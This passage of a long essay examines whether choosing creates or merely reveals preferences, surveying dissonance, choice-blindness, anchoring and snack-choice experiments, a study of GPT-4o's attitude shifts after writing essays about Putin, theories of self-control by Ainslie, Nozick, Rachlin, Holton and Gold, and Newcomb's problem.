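| Rejected poster | 5 | 4 |

The chosen poster's rating has risen by a point and the rejected one's has fallen by a point, though nobody's taste has changed. The choices have only shown which poster each person already liked more. Even if a quarter of these people pick the poster they like less, the chosen posters still average 5.5 on the second rating and the rejected ones 4.5.

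Comparing choosers with people who never choose can still give a biased result. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they first ranked lower, and researchers following Brehm's method left these people out. They could not leave out the matching people in the control group, because they didn't know what those people would have chosen. The remaining choosers were therefore more likely than the control group to have strongly preferred the higher-ranked item from the start.

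Chen and Risen found the same error in an experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Each child chose between two stickers that the child seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. Children picked the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that rejecting it made them like it less. If they had even slight preferences among the stickers, they should have picked it only about a third of the time with no change in their tastes. A child who picks sticker A over sticker B could rank the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and the third sticker, C, comes before B in two of those orders.

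Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a special case. One doubtful step assumes that if people rank one item two places above another, the gap will still average two places when they rank the items again. But gaps that are partly due to error tend to shrink in the second ranking. This problem doesn't affect the poster example, where the two initial ratings are equal. Chen and Risen's experimental evidence doesn't depend on the proof.

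### What remains after the controls

Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints after the first ranking, as in Brehm's design. The other half made the same choice only after the second ranking, and didn't know beforehand that they would make it. Choosing therefore could not have caused any spread in the second group.

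The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose between the rankings and 1.75 places for those who chose afterwards, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students chose a poster knowing they would receive it. The spreads, in the same order, were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about half of the spread in Brehm's design came from choosing and the rest reflected existing preferences.

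Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about people's tastes. In a blind choice, experimenters lead people to believe that they have picked an item when they have not. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that researchers have found spreading in this design too.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that had controlled for the possibility that choices only reflect existing preferences. The average effect of choosing on preferences was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of this size puts about 66 percent of choosers above the control group's average. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that leaving failed experiments unpublished had inflated the effect.

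The effect may not occur with every kind of option. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether merely having chosen something makes it more desirable, even when the choice was uninformative. They ran a large, preregistered online experiment in which they paid people according to their decisions, and found no such effect for decisions involving risk. They conclude that economists who infer preferences from such decisions probably don't need to worry about it.

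On balance, choosing seems to make people like some things a little more. This counts against the view that people's likings are always settled before they choose, but not against the idea that a liking exists before the choices it explains, because a liking that came from Monday's choice can still explain Tuesday's. The result gives little support to Chang's version of the commitment view, since people in these experiments don't stand behind anything or make it a reason. A slightly higher rating for a poster is also a change in taste, and it would become a change in values only if, for example, the woman began to care about Impressionist painting and to visit galleries because of it.

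### Defending a choice one did not make

In experiments on choice blindness, an experimenter shows a participant photographs of two faces and asks which is more attractive. After the participant points to one, the experimenter secretly switches the photographs, hands over the rejected one and asks why the participant chose it. Many participants don't notice the switch and give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

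Johansson, Hall and their colleagues (2013) then gave people a second round of choices between the same pairs of faces. People who had received a face they had rejected became more likely to choose it. They also rated it more attractive when they saw it on its own at the end of the experiment.

Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this result. Someone who points to face A probably finds A more attractive, so if tastes were fixed and ratings were noisy, B should do worse the next time, but it did better. The change depended on which face people thought they had chosen, or perhaps on what they said in its defence. Spending longer on a face and listing its good points might make it more attractive even to someone who knows that another person picked it.

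This result fits Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis better than any other so far. These people interpreted a choice they had never made, adopted the preference it seemed to express, and acted on that preference in the next round. Bem's theory would explain it in much the same way. On the commitment view, one might say that a person commits herself to a face by defending it, but she would then be endorsing a preference she thinks she already has, rather than knowingly creating one.

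The experiment also gives a reason to doubt people's reports about why they chose. Dietrich and List thought that honest reports could help show which motive explained a dinner guest's choice of apple. People who defend a switched photograph are presumably honest, but their explanations can't accurately describe why they pointed to the other one. They may still have preferred one face to the other.

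The new preferences probably matter little in these people's lives, since a person may not care which of two strangers is better looking. The doctor who worked for his father's approval had thirty years of evidence about himself, from his own feelings and from what other people said, so a stranger would be much less likely to convince him in a few minutes that he had always been a carpenter who cared about woodwork.

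### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments, including the one with the unpleasant noise, in which people's social security numbers affected how much money they asked for. In another, Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six ordinary products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy one.

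Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued a highly rated wine more than a lesser one. They seemed to know which items they preferred without knowing what any of them was worth in dollars.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle and, for whatever reason, she says yes. To be consistent, she must now be willing to pay at least $25 for the rare bottle. Because she treats her first answer as a precedent, her later answers will look as if they came from settled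 preferences. They call this combination of an arbitrary first answer and consistent later ones "coherent arbitrariness".

Because of such precedents, the amounts people asked for depended on the order in which they priced the noises. People who priced a 600-second noise first asked for an average of $5.16 to listen to it. Those who had already priced the shorter noises asked for $7.15, because they had to stay above their earlier prices. Similarly, people asked for $3.78 to hear 100 seconds of noise if they priced it first, but only $2.01 if they had already priced the longer ones.

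In a further experiment, 44 students priced three different unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each one, they said whether they would listen to it again for a particular sum. Half of them saw the sums 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other half saw them in reverse. For the third sound, the group that had started at 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for an average of 63 cents, while the group that had started at 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45. The first sum thus mattered more than the most recent one, which should not have happened if people treated the sums as useful information.

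Bidding against other people didn't correct the prices either. When people in small groups competed to be paid for hearing a noise, the bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in groups with a high starting figure stayed well above those in groups with a low one. The high-start groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, and the low-start groups earned 8 cents.

These precedents look rather like the ones Nozick described. The shopper's range of prices is as inexact as the weights of his student's reasons, and her first answer narrows that range. But the student knows what he is deciding, whereas the people who priced keyboards were influenced by a number they had good reason to ignore. Ariely and colleagues therefore show that a choice can set a precedent, but not that people have any reason to follow it.

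The results also matter for the pattern view, on which a preference is just a regularity in choices. A shopper who always keeps to her earlier answers could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference. An observer could fit a utility function to her choices, and the regularity would be real by Dennett's test, because the function would predict what she would pay next. On the pattern view, she has these preferences, and she would have had different ones if her social security number had been higher. People also owe many of their tastes to accidents of where they grew up, so this is not absurd. But it makes consistent choices weak evidence that a person had consistent values before making them.

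People who think values exist before choices can cite a result from the first noise experiment with social security numbers. At the end, participants ranked 300 seconds of the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or losing a phone bill. Their numbers had changed how much they asked to be paid to hear the noise but had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seem to have had a fairly stable dislike of the noise but no settled way of pricing it. This fits Infante and colleagues' view that people have underlying concerns but not complete hidden rankings. The results don't suggest that an arbitrary number could change how much people care about comfort or money in general.

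### Tastes that drift within an hour

If choosing an option makes someone rate it higher, the change may be in their opinion of the option or in what they value. Lee and Holyoak focus on ratings of an option's separate attributes. Suppose a man picks a cereal bar over a packet of crisps. He might now rate the bar as healthier than he did before, which would be a change in his opinion of the bar. Or he might rate its healthiness the same but care more about health, and only this would be a change in what he values. A single rating of how much he likes the bar can't distinguish between the two.

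In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) followed such changes over many choices. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. People picked the snack they had priced higher only 64 percent of the time.

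The usual explanation is that people have a stable value for each snack and recall it imperfectly. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a different model, in which each choice moves the values of both snacks by a small amount δ:

new value of chosen snack = old value + δ

new value of rejected snack = old value − δ

The best fit had an average δ of 18 cents. If a man initially values the bar at $1.50 and the crisps at $1.40 but picks the crisps, the model raises the crisps to $1.58 and lowers the bar to $1.32. It then predicts that he will probably take the crisps again the next time he faces that pair. These updated values predicted people's choices better than the stated prices did. They also better predicted how long people took to choose, even though Zylberberg and colleagues had not used response times to calculate them.

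Chen and Risen's objection also applies here, because the model might only be correcting inaccurate prices. To check this, Zylberberg and colleagues ran the model through each person's choices in reverse order. If the true values were fixed, the order should make no difference, but the model fitted better when it ran forwards. People offered the same two snacks twice were also more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. Each finding is hard to explain without some real change in preference during the session, which lasted about an hour.

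However, the choices may not have caused the change. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out how much they want a snack while deciding, and that the answer depends on a slowly changing state of mind. Seeing crisps might remind someone that she wants salt, and the craving could then influence her next several choices. In a simulation based on this idea, values drifted in much the same way even though no choice directly altered them. A choice would then reflect the person's current state of mind, which also affects what she picks next.

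The snack study is therefore good evidence that tastes change, but not that people create them by choosing. It fits the prior-fact view, which allows for wants as brief as hunger at noon. It fits less well with Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable, unless they describe the person as always wanting a certain balance of salt and sugar and getting it from different snacks at different times. The man's concern for his health may not have changed while his choice of snack went back and forth.

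### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Psychologists have also studied dissonance by asking people to write essays against their own opinions. People who believe they freely agreed to write such an essay tend to shift their opinions towards its conclusion, while people who had no choice usually shift little, if at all. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to these experiments, because nearly everyone agrees to write the essay, so agreeing reveals little about them.

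Lehr and colleagues tested whether choosing what to write changes GPT-4o's attitudes. In the larger of their two experiments, GPT-4o wrote 900 essays, a third in favour of Vladimir Putin, a third against him, and a third on an unrelated subject. For half of the essays, the researchers told it which kind to write. For the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. After each essay, they asked it to ignore what it had written and rate Putin on four questions.

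The ratings below are in standard deviations from the average.

| | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was about a third larger when the researchers had offered GPT-4o a choice. This could be because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality. Adjusting for these ratings made no notable difference. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the researchers also found the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

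Three quarters of the gap appeared even without a choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of this may occur because a language model generates each word based on the text before it, so praise of Putin earlier in a conversation makes later praise more likely. They argue that this can't explain the additional effect of choice. They take that effect as a sign of something that functions like a human self, though they don't claim that the model is conscious.

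Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that everything a language model produces depends on the preceding text, so any effect of the words "freely choose" does too. Small changes in a prompt often have large and puzzling effects, which can be explained without supposing that the model has a self. They repeated the first of the two experiments, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. GPT-4o's ratings still moved in the direction of the essay in those conversations.

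This shows that GPT-4o doesn't have to write an essay for the essay to affect its ratings. But the first experiment didn't compare free choice with orders, so Cummins and colleagues did not test the finding that Lehr and colleagues consider most important. Lehr and colleagues say in their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that their own new data invalidate the criticism. A more informative test would word both the offer of a choice and the order in dozens of ways. If only some wordings widened the gap, those words would probably explain it. If nearly all of them did, it would be more reasonable to say that GPT-4o responds to having a choice, whatever the mechanism.

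Even then, the result would support only a modest version of the pattern view, in which GPT-4o's attitude to Putin is a pattern in its answers during one conversation. Writing an essay doesn't change the model's parameters, so in a new conversation without the essay, GPT-4o will rate Putin as if it had never written one.

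## How self-control works when choices are seen as a series

One choice can affect the next without changing a person's tastes if she takes it as a sign of how she will choose later. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) bases a theory of willpower on this idea in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*. He first explains why the woman who means to run can prefer running when it is noon but prefer the sofa when it is seven.

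### Why the nearer reward wins

People and animals generally value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value with each day of delay. Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting fits people's choices better:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and someone can have 40 now or 100 in two days. The 100 is worth 100/3, or 33.3, to her now, so she takes the 40. Ten days earlier, the 40 was worth 40/11, or 3.6, and the 100 was worth 100/13, or 7.7, so she planned to wait. Her preference changes eight hours before she can have the smaller reward.

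An exponential discounter can be just as impatient without changing her mind. If each day of delay removes 40 percent of a reward's value, the 100 is worth 36 at the moment of choice, and she takes the 40. Ten days earlier, both rewards were worth about 0.6 percent as much to her, so she already preferred the 40.

In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso cite an experiment in which more than 90 percent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum of money to a larger, later one when both were moved further into the future. Pigeons switch too, and some take precautions against this. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) describes pigeons that got a little food soon if they pecked a red key and more food later if they didn't. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand, which only kept the red key from appearing. People do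 much the same when they buy crisps in small packets even though large ones are better value.

Many behavioral economists think that people give in because a nearby reward arouses an appetite. On this explanation, the woman at seven is overcome by a craving. Ainslie accepts that this sometimes happens, but points out that preferences also reverse when neither reward is near. People who would rather have $50 in one year than $100 in three years often prefer $100 in six years to $50 in four. People also procrastinate without feeling much excitement. If he is right, the woman may be calm at seven and still rank the sofa higher.

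It is then unclear why she ought to act on the noon preference. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, suggests that she should usually act on the preference she has for most of the time. She favours the 100 for all but the last eight hours of the ten days, and will probably regret taking the 40. Similarly, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers regard choosing a tasty food over a healthy one as a failure of self-control if it goes against a long-term goal, but not in itself. They expect to regret the choices that go against such a goal.

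Counting hours gives a strange result for a heavy smoker, who may want a cigarette for most of the day and still want to stop. Nozick could reply that she only ever wants the next cigarette, and that for most of the time before any particular cigarette she would rather not smoke it. He offers the test as a guide that other considerations can override.

### One choice or three

Suppose the same person will face the choice between 40 and 100 three times, three days apart. If she had to decide today for all three, she would compare the totals.

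| | Always take the smaller reward | Always wait for the larger one |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 40 now, worth 40 | 100 in 2 days, worth 33.3 |
| Second choice | 40 in 3 days, worth 10 | 100 in 5 days, worth 16.7 |
| Third choice | 40 in 6 days, worth 5.7 | 100 in 8 days, worth 11.1 |
| Total value today | 55.7 | 61.1 |

She now prefers to wait, although neither her tastes nor her impatience has changed. With two choices the totals would be equal, at 50 each, and adding the third makes the total for waiting larger. A hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens out, so in the later choices the larger reward has the higher discounted value. The exponential discounter would still prefer the smaller rewards after combining the choices, because they total 50.5 and the larger ones total 45.5.

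### Bargaining with later selves

Usually, though, a person doesn't have to decide the whole series at once. By her present preferences, her best plan is to take the 40 today and wait for the larger reward on the other two occasions, which is worth 40 + 16.7 + 11.1 = 67.8. When the second choice arrives, the same kind of plan will look best again. If she follows such a plan every time, she takes the smaller reward on all three occasions, which is worth only 55.7 to her today.

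Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are the woman at different times. Tonight, she would most like to stay in while all her later selves go running. Her later selves can't punish her for staying in, but they will remember that she did.

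A personal rule is a policy of treating one choice as a test case for a series of similar choices. If the woman has such a rule and stays in tonight, she can no longer expect to run on other evenings. She therefore stands to lose much more than tonight's exercise, which gives her a motive to run that she wouldn't have if she considered tonight alone.

The numbers show how strong the link between her choices has to be. Waiting today costs the person in the example 40 − 33.3 = 6.7. Waiting on both later occasions, rather than on neither, is worth 27.8 − 15.7 = 12.1 to her. Let p be her chance of waiting on each later occasion if she waits today, and q her chance if she doesn't. Waiting today is better if

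12.1 × (p − q) > 6.7

So she must think that waiting today goes with a chance of waiting later that is at least 55 percentage points higher. In a series of ten choices, a difference of 21 points is enough. (Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether this gives her a reason to wait if today's choice is only a sign of the later ones.)

On this account, expectations can sustain themselves. Two women can have the same tastes and impatience but expect different things of themselves. One has kept her rule about running for months and expects to go on keeping it, so she has a lot to lose by staying in tonight. The other has broken hers so often that another evening on the sofa will hardly change what she expects. Ainslie accepts that we therefore can't predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives. Someone who believes in prior facts can count each woman's expectations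 among them, since she has them before she chooses. But an observer who measured only how much each woman likes running and resting could not tell which of them will go out.

### What a lapse costs

A dieter who eats one piece of chocolate won't gain a detectable amount of weight, but according to Ainslie, she loses the expectation that she will stick to her diet.

Nozick draws on Ainslie's work and describes the same effect in terms of principles. In his earlier work, a decision gives weights to a person's reasons. In this account, adopting a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" makes one snack stand for all of them, so that eating it carries the disadvantages of eating them all. He asks why someone facing a snack doesn't instead adopt the principle of always giving in, and answers that temptations are spread out over time. The person is close to tonight's snack but far from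 next week's, and from that distance she would rather be healthy.

Nozick thinks that someone who breaks a principle against snacking becomes more likely to break it again, and also comes to expect that she will, although one snack doesn't force her to have another. The violation removes a barrier to later snacking, and realising this may discourage her from trying again. The more effort she has put into the principle, the less reason she has to think she could keep a different one. She can avoid these effects by dropping the principle instead of violating it, but then she faces the years of snacking it was meant to prevent.

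Because a violation does so much damage, people have reason to choose rules they can't easily bend. A drinker who resolves never to drink can't argue with himself about a third glass, as he could if he had resolved to drink moderately. The stricter rule is easier to check, but it may rule out a harmless toast at his daughter's wedding. Nozick suggests people can soften a rule while keeping it definite by changing what it applies to. For instance, someone could resolve to skip dessert on most evenings of every week, so that each week becomes the test case.

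Exceptions are a further difficulty. If the woman sprains her ankle, she should obviously stay at home. But Ainslie observes that people often give in by finding loopholes in their own resolutions, and once she has excused herself for a sprain, she may start to wonder whether a stiff knee is also an excuse. She might run on the bad ankle to protect the rule. For this reason, Ainslie and Monterosso hold that strength of will is very different from rationality. They also hold that their theory predicts disorders of too much control.

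A person can also raise the stakes on purpose. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control* draws lessons from Gandhi and a nineteenth-century Prussian prince. It explains the success of such resolutions partly by delay discounting and partly by the correspondence between what people say and what they do. Nozick considers a similar device, a principle of never violating any principle. It might make each violation less likely, but even the smallest one would damage a person's trust in all her resolutions.

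### Experiments on bundled rewards

Ainslie claims that people add up the discounted values of the rewards in a series. He also claims that a person can link her choices just by treating each one as a test case. The first claim is much easier to test, because an experimenter can make one choice settle the whole series.

In 2001, Kirby and Guastello had some students choose once a week for five weeks between a smaller reward at once and a larger one a week later, and had others make all five choices on the first day. Ainslie reports that the students who chose week by week were much more likely to take the smaller reward, whether it was money or pizza. In 2003, he and Monterosso found the same pattern in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the rat result supports the claim about how values add up but not the one about test cases.

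A series of rewards is also worth more in total than a single reward, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) therefore kept the totals constant. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later. Each total came in one, three or nine equal payments, and the interval between payments was the same as the delay before the first payment of the $1,000. They adjusted this delay until each person was indifferent between the two.

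The last column of the table below shows the delays calculated by adding up hyperbolic values, for someone who is indifferent at 266 days with a single payment.

| Number of payments | Average delay at indifference | Delay implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

The formula predicts well on average but much less well for individuals. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its predictions for about a third of the participants were too long or too short by a factor of at least seven.

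Bundling also works with losses. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) gave 302 cigarette smokers similar choices, with half the smokers imagining gains of money and half imagining losses. Larger bundles made both groups give more weight to later outcomes, and the effect was greater for losses. A smoker might therefore do better to think about the series of harms from smoking than about the series of benefits from stopping, though imaginary financial losses are quite different from damage to one's health.

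Testing the second claim requires leaving people free to change their minds. Hofmeyr and colleagues did this with smokers in 2011, using a design like Kirby and Guastello's. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes three groups. The first made a new choice each time. The second also chose each time, but were told at the start that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. The third made a single choice for the whole series. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was the most patient.

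The evidence from suggestion is weaker than the evidence from forced bundles. According to Stein and Madden, Kirby and Guastello's suggestion had a statistically significant effect on choices of food but not a significant one on choices of money. Some participants may also have taken the suggestion as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Ainslie says that the claim about test cases is not well suited to experiment, and he defends it partly with thought experiments.

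Thinking about a series can also make it easier to give in. Someone may order a pastry on Monday because she is sure she will have porridge for the rest of the week. Ainslie's theory allows for this, since the person ordering doesn't regard Monday's choice as a precedent for the others. But reminding people of future choices isn't enough to help them resist, because they also have to expect those choices to resemble the present one.

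### Patterns worth more than their parts

The psychologist Howard Rachlin agreed that people control themselves by seeing single acts as parts of something larger, but he denied that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who leaves an hour-long symphony three minutes before the end loses more than a twentieth of her enjoyment. An alcoholic may find that a drink is better than no drink on every evening, even though a sober year is much better than a year of drinking. On Rachlin's view, the alcoholic controls himself by following the more valuable pattern, and he will be reluctant to interrupt it once it is under way.

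Siegel and Rachlin (1995), in *Soft commitment*, tested this reluctance in four hungry pigeons. The birds could get 2.5 seconds of access to grain after a 0.5-second delay, or 4.5 seconds of access after a 3.5-second delay. When a single peck determined the reward, they preferred the smaller one. They got the larger one more often in another condition, where they had to peck 31 times and could divide the first 30 pecks between the two keys however they liked.

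Hyperbolic discounting explains part of this result. If k is 1 per second, a pigeon more than 2.25 seconds away from the final peck will prefer the larger reward, so it should begin on that key. But as the final peck approaches, its preference should reverse, and it is free to switch keys. Rachlin's explanation is that a bird that has been pecking one key tends to continue.

A long run of pecks does not seem to make pigeons more patient by itself. In *Effects of pre-trial response requirements on self-control choices by rats and pigeons*, Mazur had animals respond either once or 40 times before each choice. The extra responses moved rats towards the larger reward in some conditions but had no consistent effect on pigeons. Because these responses were not part of the choice, the result gives some support to Rachlin's idea that the pecks helped pigeons by committing them to a key. The comparison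 is only suggestive, since the procedures differ in other ways.

People can use the same reluctance deliberately. Nozick describes someone who buys concert tickets months in advance, although she could get them at the door, because she knows that she will want to stay home that night and that she hates to waste money. Economists usually say that money already spent shouldn't affect a decision. Nozick replies that even if caring about it is irrational, it can be rational to use one irrational tendency to control another.

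Rachlin's account fits the pattern view closely. It holds that to value sobriety is to live soberly over a long period, and an observer doesn't need to suppose that an alcoholic who does this is bargaining with himself. It is less clear how the value of a sober year can affect what he does on a particular evening. If it affects him because he thinks about the year, then a present state of mind explains his choice. If he isn't thinking about it, calling the pattern valuable seems to describe his sobriety without explaining how he managed it.

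### Resolutions that stay closed

All the accounts so far make self-control depend on what a person stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks it often depends on not recalculating those gains and losses. On his view, a resolution is an intention someone forms to defeat inclinations she expects to have later, and she exercises willpower by not reconsidering it. Michael Bratman had earlier argued that intentions in general help people with limited time by settling questions in advance.

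Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* uses an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin to show why it could help to make a resolution and not reconsider it. Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday, but has to miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and then 13 to her, so she would do best to miss the first. But she gives double weight to whatever happens this week, so on the first Saturday she compares 6 for tonight's film with 5 for next week's and goes out. She goes out again on the next two Saturdays, when she compares 10 with 8 and then 16 with 13, and so has to miss the film worth 13. If she had resolved to write the report on the first Saturday and not reconsidered, she would have missed only the film worth 3.

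Bratman's point about limited time doesn't fully explain why she should leave the question closed. As Gold argues, reopening a question wastes effort if one would reach the same answer, but people make resolutions when they expect to reach a different one. Remembering on Saturday that she resolved to stay in is a sign that she now wants to go out. If only her present preferences matter, she should abandon the resolution. Bratman also argues that a person can have reason to keep to a plan if she would later be glad she had kept to it and would regret having given it up. This helps with the report, but only if she cares at the time about what she will think later.

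Ainslie objects to any theory on which a person resists temptation only by keeping it out of consideration. He thinks people can resist while paying full attention to what they are giving up. The woman can lie on the sofa, think about how comfortable it is, and still get up. Holton can reply that thinking about a temptation is different from reopening the question of whether to give in to it. That distinction seems real, but it will often be hard to tell which she is doing.

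### A team of selves

Gold proposes that people can resist temptation by changing the question they ask themselves. Decision theorists often treat someone who makes a series of choices as a series of agents, each existing at one time and acting on her preferences at that time. Gold adds a further agent, the person over time. Someone facing temptation can ask what she should do now, or what she should do as a person whose life extends over years. If she asks the second question, she works out the best plan for the person over time and does her present part in it, as a footballer might pass when he would personally prefer to shoot.

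Gold's main example is a student, Jo, who can study or rest on each of two days before an exam. She loses 3 to discomfort each day she studies, and gains 10 on the third day only if she has studied on both days. The totals for Jo's whole life are as follows.

| | Second day: study | Second day: rest |
|---|---|---|
| First day: study | −3 − 3 + 10 = 4 | −3 |
| First day: rest | −3 | 0 |

On the first day, Jo doesn't know whether she will still be thinking as a member of the team on the second. If p is the chance that she will, studying is the better choice for the team when

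4p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent. This matches the common experience that it is pointless to start a diet one expects to abandon. Gold acknowledges that the result depends on the pass mark. If each day of study added 5 to the result separately, it would always be worth more than it cost, and Jo as a team member should study whatever she expected to do the next day. Gold thinks that people often create thresholds for themselves, as when a dieter aims to lose a kilo or fit into a dress.

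The pass mark also makes the temptation weaker than it looks. After studying on the first day, Jo can gain 10 on the third day by giving up 3 on the second. She will do that without team reasoning unless she weights her present comfort more than three and a third times as heavily as her later benefit. The double weight that leads to missing the best film would not stop her. Jo therefore needs team reasoning only if she is very short-sighted, or so worried about the second day that she never starts.

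Gold can explain why resolutions help without claiming that people must avoid reconsidering them. Remembering a resolution may make the woman think of her long-term interests, and so prompt her to think as the person over time. If she then reconsiders, she may well reach the same conclusion as before. The suggestion in Hofmeyr's experiment could have worked the same way, by making smokers think of themselves over a longer period rather than fear a bad precedent. But Gold leaves open why someone should identify with the person over time. A woman who asks only what suits her now and stays on the sofa makes no mistake about the means to her ends.

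### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the woman has resolved to run every evening in June and plans to stop in July. On the evening of 30 June, she wants to stay in.

| Account | What she values at seven o'clock | Whether she is likely to run |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules (Ainslie) | Whichever prospect is worth more to her now, including what she expects of herself later | Less likely than on other evenings, since few later runs depend on it |
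| Principles (Nozick) | Comfort, set against everything that breaking the principle would stand for | Likely, if she thinks a lapse would weaken her other principles |
| Patterns (Rachlin) | The month of running as a whole | More likely, since she would spoil a nearly complete pattern |
| Resolutions (Holton) | Perhaps comfort above all, though she leaves the question closed | As likely as on any other evening |
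| Team of selves (Gold) | What is best for her over time, if she identifies with the person over time | Likely only if the last run still makes a worthwhile difference |

The last evening is awkward for Ainslie's account because the problem can spread to earlier evenings. If the woman expects to stay in on 30 June whatever happens, then on 29 June she has no later run to protect, and the same reasoning applies on 28 June. His defenders can answer that most series have no known end and that a lapse may also damage her confidence in other rules, as Nozick suggests. But it would count against the account if people kept short, self-contained resolutions to the last day as reliably as open-ended ones.

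A second test is to ask people, when temptation is strongest, to reconsider whether to resist it. If Holton is right, reconsidering should make them give in more often, whereas on Ainslie's view the effect should depend on what they think about, because someone who remembers how much her rule has achieved may become more determined to keep it.

The accounts also disagree about how a lapse affects the next day's choice. On Ainslie's account, a woman who skipped her run on Tuesday has less reason to run on Wednesday, because she now expects less of herself. Gold's account implies something similar when there is a threshold, since a lapse may push p below the level at which it is worth carrying on. But on Holton's account, she may have failed to act on her resolution without revising it, in which case it still applies on Wednesday. A researcher could ask people in advance whether missing one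 day would show that they were bound to fail, then check whether those who said yes were the ones who gave up after missing a day.

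## Whether a choice's bearing on later choices is a reason to make it

On Ainslie's account, the woman gets off the sofa partly because tonight's choice is evidence of what she will do on other evenings. But a choice can be evidence of later choices without helping to cause them. If running tonight is only a sign that she will run tomorrow, it isn't obvious that this gives her a reason to run. Decision theorists have argued about reasons of this kind since 1969, when Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

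### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky (2010) describes the puzzle in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A predictor who has never been wrong offers someone two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only box B, or nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Should she take both boxes or only box B?

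According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge each option by how good the news of choosing it would be. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge it by what it would bring about. Fusco (2023) sets out the formulas side by side. In slightly different notation, they are:

EDT: value of A = sum, over all states S, of P(S given A) × V(A and S)

CDT: value of A = sum, over all states S, of P_A(S) × V(A and S)

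A is an act, S is a way the world might be, and V is the value of doing A when the world is that way. P(S given A) is the probability the agent gives S on learning that she does A. P_A(S) is the probability that S would hold if she did A, so it differs from her current estimate of S only where doing A would affect whether S holds.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. On EDT, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she should take only box B. On CDT, her choice can't change the probability m that the million is already there. Taking only box B is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever m is, so she should take both.

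Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave rich. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this answer consistent but not very satisfying.

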